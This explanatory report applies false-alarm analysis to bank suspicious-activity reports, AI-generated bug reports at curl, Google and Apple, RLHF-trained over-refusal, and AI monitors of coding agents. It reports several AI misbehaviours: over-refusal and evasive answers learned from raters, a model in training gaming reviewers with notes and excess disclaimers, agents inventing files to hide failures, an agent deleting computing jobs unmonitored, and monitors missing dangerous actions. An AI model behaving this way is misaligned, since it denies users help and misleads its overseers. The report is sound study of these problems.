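*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to study how inspections affected banks' reports. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model if the Italian banks had been monitoring too little, since more pressure should then improve their reporting. But it contradicts the simpler idea that pressure on a source always makes its warnings worse.

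American institutions now file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the yearly total rose every year from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three companies in the 2025 fiscal year. Large institutions file many of the reports, and FinCEN calculated that ten filers sent about 45 percent of them in 2024.

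These reports still inform investigators, who searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in 2025, though the data also include routine reports of large cash transactions. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched the data in 94 percent of their cases. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads, although FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low.

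But most of this use is not a response to a warning. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name and find a report that nobody read when it arrived. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations that the tax agency opened in 2025 began with a filing from a financial institution. Suspects in five kinds of FBI investigation appeared in about 20,000 of that year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4 percent. This percentage is not a positive predictive value, because other agencies also use the reports and some become useful years later. But it does suggest that the reports work better as a searchable record than as 4.8 million separate warnings.

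### Invented flaws at curl

People who send AI-written reports of software flaws have affected reviewers more directly. The curl project's maintainers could not safely ignore a report of a serious flaw, because the program has an estimated 30 billion installations. The project also paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send reports even when they had found very little.

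Some of those reports were entirely made up. One in Stenberg's slides blamed a function that does not exist for a crash that does not happen. It included output from a debugging tool, which is normally strong evidence, but that was made up too. Stenberg called the result "signal to noise bankruptcy" and mentioned the burnout that comes from having to reply "This isn't real" many times a day.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the announcement, in which the project blamed the bounty for tempting people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith". Ending the bounty removed at least the part of G, the gain from acceptance in the formula, that curl controlled. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a reporting platform, to the software site GitHub. *curl security moves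 again* (2026) soon called that move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne without restoring the bounty.

The quality of the reports improved dramatically from March 2026, only weeks after the bounty ended. When someone asked online what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the bounty may also have helped, because people who no longer expected payment may have stopped sending made-up reports. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better AI models, which started finding real bugs at about the same time.

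### Google closes a door and Apple limits a queue

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google explained that automated submissions had increased sharply and that "the vast majority" of them were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

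Despite the pause, Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, where one flaw can affect many other programs, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). It is also still processing reports that arrived before the deadline. Google directs researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements, and plans to give an update in early 2027. Paying for improvements gives people less reason to invent problems, because they have to supply working code as well as a description of a danger.

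Google was receiving mostly invalid reports months after curl's had improved, but this is only weak evidence that bounties were the problem. Google has not published the number of invalid reports or explained exactly what it counts as valid. At curl, about 15 percent of reports describe a confirmed vulnerability, so most of its reports are also not valid in that narrow sense. Many of those are still useful because they describe real bugs.

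凤凰网's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the *Financial Times*, reports that AI-generated reports of non-existent flaws were overwhelming Apple's review system. In June 2026, Apple responded by limiting how many reports each researcher could have open at once. It also added a 30-day cooling-off period, but researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time. People still verify every report, though Apple also uses AI to help sort them.

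The limit soon blocked a real warning. Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, had used ChatGPT to find what it said were more than 50 flaws in Apple's macOS within three weeks. One could let an attacker take full control of a Mac through its screen-sharing feature. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) reports an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000 for the attack. Bynario had already submitted five reports that year, so Apple's system refused another.

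Apple's limit on reports stopped this one from reaching its reviewers, so they did not overlook it. Some headlines nevertheless gave the impression that the flaw had disappeared among thousands of false reports. The delay ended fairly quickly. *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Apple contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, on July 27. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) adds that Apple credited Bynario in its security notice.

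To Apple, Bynario may have looked much like the people the limit was meant to restrain. It was a small company using a chatbot to produce dozens of claims in a few weeks, and by November 2025 Apple had fixed only one of the eight flaws Bynario had reported that year. A limit on the number of reports blocks a researcher with many true warnings as readily as one with many false ones. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) points out that verifying a report takes people much longer than generating one.

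### Sound reports that still overwhelm reviewers

In autumn 2026, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. Most were accurate about the code, though much too long. He rejected the advice to "ignore the slop", since ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed.

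The threshold formula supports this. If 15 percent of reports describe real vulnerabilities, investigating one is worthwhile as long as missing a vulnerability is at least about six times as bad as a wasted investigation. That is clearly true of a serious flaw in a program with billions of installations, but much less clear for the strange combinations of options that AI tools now test, many of which nobody would use. Stenberg thinks treating these as vulnerabilities protects no users and creates work for everyone who has to respond. But a maintainer has to study a report before knowing which kind it is.

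Assessing a real bug takes longer than showing that a reported one is made up. Stenberg writes in his slides that the work takes hours to days per issue and that "Higher quality reports take more time". A maintainer can stop after discovering that a function does not exist, but with a real bug they have to work out whether an attacker could use it, how serious it would be and when it entered the code. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw, so a true report can add nothing new.

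Stenberg wrote in spring 2026 that vulnerability reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day (*The pressure*). Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them and described a responsibility that the team felt unable to set aside. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team recovered, returned to neglected work and needed no emergency measures.

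For a month, curl followed the policy of dismissing everything, apparently without harm. In August Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but said it would be surprising if they had. The risk became easier to see on September 15, when a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was curl's first flaw rated "high" severity since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had reported it at the beginning of July, the report could have waited a month.

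The researcher had found that flaw with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Maintainers had good reason to take the service's next warnings seriously, and in late October curl signed up for regular scans. On November 5 the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities.

| The maintainers' verdict | Number of the 45 findings |
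|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

If the maintainers had made the change suggested by the completely wrong finding, they would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 findings identified something to fix, so the service was good at finding defects but poor at judging how dangerous they were. Similarly, an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team agreed with only one.

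The team has responded to the volume of reports by demanding more evidence, which in signal detection terms is a less negative criterion. It now classifies unlikely problems as ordinary bugs when it might once have called them minor vulnerabilities. The 11 percent confirmation rate for the November scan is therefore hard to compare with earlier rates, because some of the drop comes from stricter judging. The team can only become so strict, because if it refuses to list a real vulnerability in the international catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else can list it.

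Since October 26, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this will give attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users can install a fix. Some of the burden has therefore shifted from curl's maintainers to its users.

### Exploitation or only load?

The invented reports that curl received while it offered bounties fit the description of exploitation well, because their senders stood to gain from a careful reviewer's reluctance to dismiss them. The project concluded that some senders had acted in bad faith, though others may have sincerely believed a chatbot. The maintainers had to do the same work either way, but a sincere sender might stop after learning that the claim was false, while someone seeking the bounty would stop only when the chance of getting it or its amount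 changed.

The flood of reports since March looks mostly like heavy volume rather than deliberate exploitation. Curl pays nothing for reports, most of them describe something real, and the project asked for Anthropic's scans. In their public explanations, curl, Google and Apple don't accuse anyone of sending reports to hide a particular flaw. That tactic would be the clearest example of exploiting reviewers' attention.

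Researchers and companies can still gain from having a finding count as a vulnerability instead of a bug, because a published vulnerability is much better publicity than an ordinary bug fix. The security company Aisle, for instance, has found more of curl's published vulnerabilities than anyone else, and it used the number from one audit as the title of a blog post. Stenberg has only praise for Aisle's work, so this example is not evidence of abuse.

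Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. If reporters only found severity hard to judge, we might expect them to understate it about as often as they overstate it. They may overstate it because they want credit, or out of the same caution that leads engineers to set alarm thresholds too low. It may also be that the security team never sees the understated reports, because someone who underestimates a flaw may file it as an ordinary bug. The available figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

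Attackers who send no reports can also benefit from the maintainers' backlog of reports. In April, Stenberg observed that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools and exploit them while maintainers are still working through the queue.

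## Why do AI models learn refusals and cautious answers that raters approve?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, so a model can learn preferences that its raters share. If careful raters favour refusals by default, the model can learn to refuse harmless questions, even if no one set out to exploit those raters.

### How a rater's choice changes a model

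In the best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer by predicting how raters would judge it. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from the model it started as.

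Raters never see most of the answers their choices affect. When a rater hesitates over a borderline question about medicines and picks the refusal, that single choice may lead the reward model to favor refusals on every similar question. The rater also loses nothing when a user goes without an answer.

Rating instructions can favor a reply with no content before the rater has thought about the answers. If the task is to pick the less harmful of two answers, such a reply might tie with the other but is very unlikely to be judged more harmful.

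### A slight preference can become a near-certainty

Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare two harmless answers to a borderline question, one direct and one evasive, and prefer the evasive one 60 percent of the time. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

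The last step of training looks for the highest average score after subtracting the penalty. The size of the penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have departed from the starting model's. At the best trade-off, training has multiplied the starting odds between two answers by

e^(score gap / β)

If β is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the chatbot's odds of giving the evasive answer become about 58 to 1, or 98 percent, although raters preferred that answer in only 60 percent of comparisons. With a β of 1, the chatbot would have matched the raters' 60 percent.

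| How often raters prefer the evasive answer | Evasive answers after training, if half were evasive before | Evasive answers after training, if 1% were evasive before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 52% | 69% | 2% |
| 55% | 88% | 7% |
| 60% | 98% | 37% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The same arithmetic works against evasion if raters lean the other way. Suppose half of the comparisons come from raters judging harmlessness, who prefer the evasive answer 60 percent of the time, and half from raters judging helpfulness, who prefer it 20 percent of the time. Overall, raters prefer the evasive answer 40 percent of the time, and the direct answer ends up ahead by 58 to 1. A developer can turn a very evasive chatbot into a very direct one by changing the mix of comparisons.

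These figures assume that the Bradley-Terry model is right, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the best trade-off, though real training often stops earlier. The Bradley-Terry model also puts every answer on one shared scale, which fits badly if 40 percent of raters consistently want direct answers and the rest consistently don't.

Errors in the reward model can distort the result further. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained chatbots against one reward model and scored the answers with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model the chatbots were trained against gave higher scores than the other. The chatbots had adapted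 to that model's mistakes as well as to what raters wanted.

### Evasive answers at Anthropic in 2022

The same experiments, at the AI company Anthropic, produced a clear case of learned evasion. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and chose between two answers at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better answer, while those working on harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer. Training then favoured the other one. Many of the early chatbots gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

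Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" would probably earn a very good harmlessness score. A model can learn to reply this way just by recognising requests that sound harmful, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at predicting raters' choices about the other, so a reward model for harmlessness usually gave the less helpful answer a higher score. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

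In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced an earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. After one objectionable question, that assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

The crowdworkers may not have liked evasive answers, even though their choices favored them. They were told to pick the more harmful of two answers, which would almost never be a refusal, whatever they thought of it. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this instruction may have contributed to the assistant's evasiveness. When the researchers later compared finished models, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The harmlessness score of the assistant trained on the older comparisons then fell late in its training, and the researchers suspected this was because it had grown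 more evasive. The new crowdworkers came from a different company, so the new instruction may not explain the whole change.

*Constitutional AI* also replaced human judgements of harmlessness with an AI's. A model compared pairs of answers using short written principles, and the researchers combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it became overly harsh or added stock phrases telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

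Some later instructions to raters penalise empty refusals. Under the instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a bare refusal scores zero for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step, and only detailed, well-reasoned explanations get the top scores. This removes the reward for "I can't answer that", but it may reward a long, persuasive account of a danger that doesn't exist.

Other training methods can have the same side effect. *Adversarial DPO* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, tended to make answers more evasive even in ordinary conversation. The paper argues that an evasive answer is a safe compromise when the comparisons reflect conflicting values.

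### Users punish refusals more than AI judges do

Ordinary users dislike refusals, so a chatbot trained only on their votes would probably refuse less. Developers also use AI models as judges, both to test chatbots and to supply training comparisons, and these judges can rate refusals more favorably than users do.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how people and AI models judge refusals. It used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, then judged the same pairs. *Ethical refusals* cited harm, law or morality, while *technical refusals* cited a limitation such as a lack of live data. The table shows how often each kind of answer won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

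| Kind of answer | Users: won / lost | GPT-4o: won / lost | Llama 3 70B: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% / 33% | 46% / 44% | 50% / 47% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% / 51% | 31% / 50% | 27% / 58% |
| Technical refusal | 16% / 46% | 27% / 59% | 24% / 66% |

The AI judges declared fewer ties, which partly explains their higher winning percentages. But after adjusting for answer length and other differences, Pasch found that an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. For technical refusals, the reduction was 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and 29 with Llama.

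The judges were therefore lenient mainly towards refusals that warned of something wrong. This leniency may have been justified, because ethical refusals tend to answer more dangerous prompts than technical ones do. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, ethical refusals lost more often than they won, so training on its verdicts would encourage refusals only for the kinds of prompt where it chose them over the other answer. Both judges are now old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

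Users are biased too, since a person with a dangerous request has as much reason to vote against a refusal as a person with a harmless one. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in a user study that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial answers. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people considered the response, and the user's intent explained 0.04 percent. Ratings from such users would be a poor way to teach a model which requests to refuse.

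Refusals can also drive users away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched the chat logs of 15 models for nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no clear effect. In one case, more users seemed to continue after a refusal, but they were retrying the request. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a commercial reason to reduce refusals, whatever its raters prefer.

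Cautious wording can also make an AI judge too lenient towards a harmful answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that was asked in Telugu, an Indian language, for help with a deceptive advertising campaign. The model gave detailed steps and ended with a short section on ethics. The AI judge accepted the answer because of that section.

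### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal is a kind of false alarm, so measuring it requires prompts that look dangerous but are known to be harmless. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 AI-generated prompts. Both tests also include some harmful requests, so a model cannot do well by answering everything.

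Recent *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, show mixed results on over-refusal. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports very low rates of over-refusal on questions about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But the card for a smaller Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, reports that on cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also refused more of the harmless ones. A more cautious criterion would produce this pattern, although the model's ability to tell malicious requests from harmless ones may also have changed.

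Professional work can involve disturbing material that test questions don't cover. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found refusals in 6.4 percent of translations and 7.2 percent of summaries. A description of a violent crime may look like a dangerous request, but a court still needs it translated. The researchers also tried to measure how often models toned down the material, but the AI models they used as judges could not score this consistently. A court will notice a refusal but may not notice that a model has softened a witness statement, which could mislead it.

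### What a refusal can hide

When a model refuses on safety grounds, the real cause may be a misread request, a lack of ability or a lack of effort, and the refusal can be worded the same way in each case.

The clearest example of a misreading also comes from the Telugu tests. A prompt asked whether a named student at a particular school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. One model garbled the name and the school, then refused because it had no access to private information about individuals. Refusing to discuss a student's ethnicity was reasonable, so a rater who looked only at the refusal would have marked it correct and missed the misreading.

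Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted refusals by the reason the model gave, such as inability, the developer's policy or ethics. They gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, most of which usually gave ethical reasons. Citing inability makes the system seem at fault, while citing policy makes the company seem at fault and citing ethics makes the user seem at fault. They judged compliance by the content of each answer, because models often announced a refusal and then did the task, or agreed to do it and then did not. All of the prompts were harmful, so the study did not measure how often models give a false safety reason for refusing a harmless request.

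There is less evidence that models use safety as an excuse for inability or low effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting one source for another. Those agents pretended to have succeeded, so they gave false reassurance rather than false warnings.

Training could still encourage models to give false safety reasons for refusing. If a judge scores "this could be harmful" above "I don't know how to do this", a model that cannot do a task will get a better score by citing harm. Pasch's results suggest that using GPT-4o as the judge would create this incentive, since it penalised ethical refusals less than technical ones. Training on users' votes would instead favour admitting inability over citing harm.

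Reviewers rarely discover such errors because a refusal gives them little to check. A maintainer can check a reported software flaw against the code, but a reviewer has no withheld answer to examine. The reviewer has to judge whether the request was dangerous and whether the model could have handled it, which may take an expert if the question is technical. A rater who accepts an unnecessary refusal may also never learn that a user went without help.

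Asking the model again is an easy but partial check. Kireyev's method works because models sometimes answer a prompt that they refuse on another occasion. When that happens, neither inability nor a fixed rule explains the refusal well.

Tired reviewers could make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents for long periods start approving fluent explanations without much scrutiny. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training may favour outputs that are easy to approve, and the rater becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel". The paper predicts this feedback loop but does not measure it. The prediction would apply to plausible refusals as much as to plausible plans.

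### Developers' responses and their costs

OpenAI introduced *safe completions* with GPT-5 in 2025. This training method judges whether the model's answer is safe, instead of training the model to decide whether the user's intent is good or bad and then answer fully or refuse. The model can then respond to a question about a dangerous virus with a general explanation that leaves out laboratory instructions. But a legitimate researcher may need the details it leaves out.

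In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to what people want, within firm limits and subject to human oversight. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This makes sense if dangerous requests are more common among those users, but users flagged by mistake will get more unnecessary refusals.

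Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. For its most capable models, however, the company relies on *classifiers*, separate systems that screen requests and can be much more cautious than the model itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and *distillation*, the training of another model on Fable 5's outputs. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers many of the flagged requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the current Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos.

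Routing a request to a weaker model does less harm to an innocent user than refusing it, so the threshold formula justifies flagging on weaker evidence. Suppose helping with a dangerous request is 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and a weaker answer is a fifth as bad for the user as no answer. The ratio of harms rises from 50 to 250, and the threshold for flagging falls from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent, provided the weaker model can't give dangerous help. Frequent false flags therefore don't prove that the classifiers are badly adjusted.

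The flags were frequent in some subjects. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks in the company's general index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software developer paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark because cybersecurity safeguards affected tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

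Users may not realise that an answer is worse because of caution. In July, many thought Fable 5 had become less capable, but according to paddo, a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Still, Anthropic was not offering these users an unrestricted model, so the realistic alternative for most of them was a weaker model for every request.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent to limit false alarms, while continuing to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the reduction does not show that the earlier safeguards were too strict. Suppose they blocked 1,000 requests and the new ones would block 150. If just one of the other 850 was dangerous, the stricter safeguards were worth keeping only if answering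 it would have been more than 849 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, which could be true of help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic made a similar judgement about cybersecurity in September. It wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution" because the model had become more capable. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

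### When a calm answer is the dangerous one

An AI model can also do harm by not being cautious enough. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an assistant that advises people on preparing for bad weather. The test cases came from October 2026 records, 69 with a US National Weather Service alert in force and 32 without. The model gave advice on the same cases with and without access to the alerts.

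| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm when there was no alert | Moderate or greater alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, plus an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

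Without the alerts, the model gave both false reassurance and false alarms. In 38 percent of the alert cases, it described calm conditions or no immediate threat, though it never stated outright that there was no alert. It also raised at least a minor alarm on almost every quiet day. Making it warn more often would have reduced the false reassurance but increased the false alarms, whereas giving it the alerts eliminated the false reassurance.

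Asking the model for caution did little to make up for the missing information. The model was instructed to admit that it could not see live alerts and to refer people to official sources, but it made the admission in only 12 of 69 cases. The rate of false reassurance rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant.

Access to the alerts alone did not prevent false alarms either. One sentence added to the neutral instructions told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. This reduced the number of quiet days with any alarm from 28 to 10. Removing that sentence from the full instructions made almost no difference, so something else in them was also preventing false alarms.

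This was a small study of one model, and none of the alerts was in the most severe category. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to label the answers. The first round of labelling found false reassurance in 9.1 percent of the full assistant's answers, but the figure fell to zero under a more detailed scheme written afterwards. That change makes the zero less certain, but it is small compared with the gap between the versions with and without alerts.

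In a fifth version, the prompt contained only the question of how to prepare in a given place. In all 69 alert cases, the model asked what the user was preparing for and gave no advice about the location. It never gave false reassurance, so a rater who checked only for that would have given these useless replies a perfect score.

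## What happens when an AI monitor's flags are sent for review?

AI companies now let agents write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs, and they use other AI models to check what the agents did. People see only a small part of this activity, because software first discards almost everything that looks harmless. Too much or too little caution can enter at any step.

### From an agent's action to a person's desk

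An agent carries out a task and leaves a transcript of its actions. A monitor scores how suspicious the transcript is and flags it if the score is above a threshold. A first reviewer, often another AI model, rereads the flagged transcripts and discards those that seem harmless. People examine the rest and decide what to do about them. Much of this monitoring is *offline*, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published information about their offline monitoring.

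An agent can learn to sound cautious for a reviewer's benefit. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when the task didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn these habits again.

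The developer controls how readily the monitor raises flags by setting its instructions and threshold. The first reviewer usually leans toward dismissing flags, because its main job is to remove false alarms. A final human reviewer may accept a doubtful flag for fear of missing something serious, or dismiss it after seeing many harmless ones.

Company leaders can be cautious too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because a model had attacked real targets on the internet during a British government test. Anthropic raised the rating even though it acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

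According to the same summary, Anthropic's monitors and a second-stage filter together send its researchers about 50 transcripts a week, one of the few published figures on volume. Researchers should have time to read that many carefully, so alert fatigue is probably a smaller problem than the activity they never see. The monitors cover some kinds of internal traffic completely but sample only 0.2 percent of others, including the traffic in which the incidents behind the higher rating occurred. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff learned about it from the deletions.

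### What a second look removes

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for a related system, the *auto mode* of its coding agent Claude Code, in which a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". A second stage then reasons through only the actions the first stage flagged.

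Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those results.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.9 | 3.6 |
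| Criterion (c) | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous, if one action in 1,000 is | 1% | 17% |

The second stage made the system better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, but also much less cautious. It missed only about five more of the 52 actions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A larger test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data showed the same pattern, with misses rising from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

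If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. A false block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent learns why the classifier stopped it and looks for another way. Losing a production database could easily be more than 780 times as bad as a retry, which would favour using only the cautious first stage. But Claude Code hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session, and the first stage alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions.

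In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". It is the counterpart of an alarm-shaped output, because something that looked like permission cancelled a true warning.

Anthropic's offline monitoring also has a second stage, which can discard true flags before they reach a person. Anthropic tests its monitors with *synthetic attacks*, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones reach a person. The results from auto mode suggest that the two figures could differ considerably.

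A monitor can raise too many flags for people to read them all, so companies cannot simply remove the model that reviews flags first. After learning that models under test had reached real computer systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

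### AI reviewers that reject sound work

A model that reviews another model's work often receives that model's account of how carefully it did the job. The experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier tested whether such accounts make a reviewer gullible or suspicious.

Each of the 19 tasks was to find a restaurant that met several conditions, such as a low price and good service. The reviewing model was given the candidates, extracts from real customer reviews and another assistant's recommendation, which either met every condition or broke exactly one. The other assistant gave anything from no account of its work to a long list of checks, including a claim to have re-examined the condition that a wrong recommendation broke. When the recommendation was wrong, the extracts always included one that exposed the error. Five models made 4,551 usable judgments.

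The models caught nearly every error, and they named the broken condition in 98 percent of the errors they caught. The rise in wrong rejections mentioned earlier was for Qwen3-Next, but two other models also rejected much more correct work as the accounts became more detailed.

| Model | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, fullest account | Correct work rejected, fullest account and labelled evidence |
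|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. Their rates rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent, and neither trend was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues cannot say why they were steadier, because the five models differed in size, developer and training.

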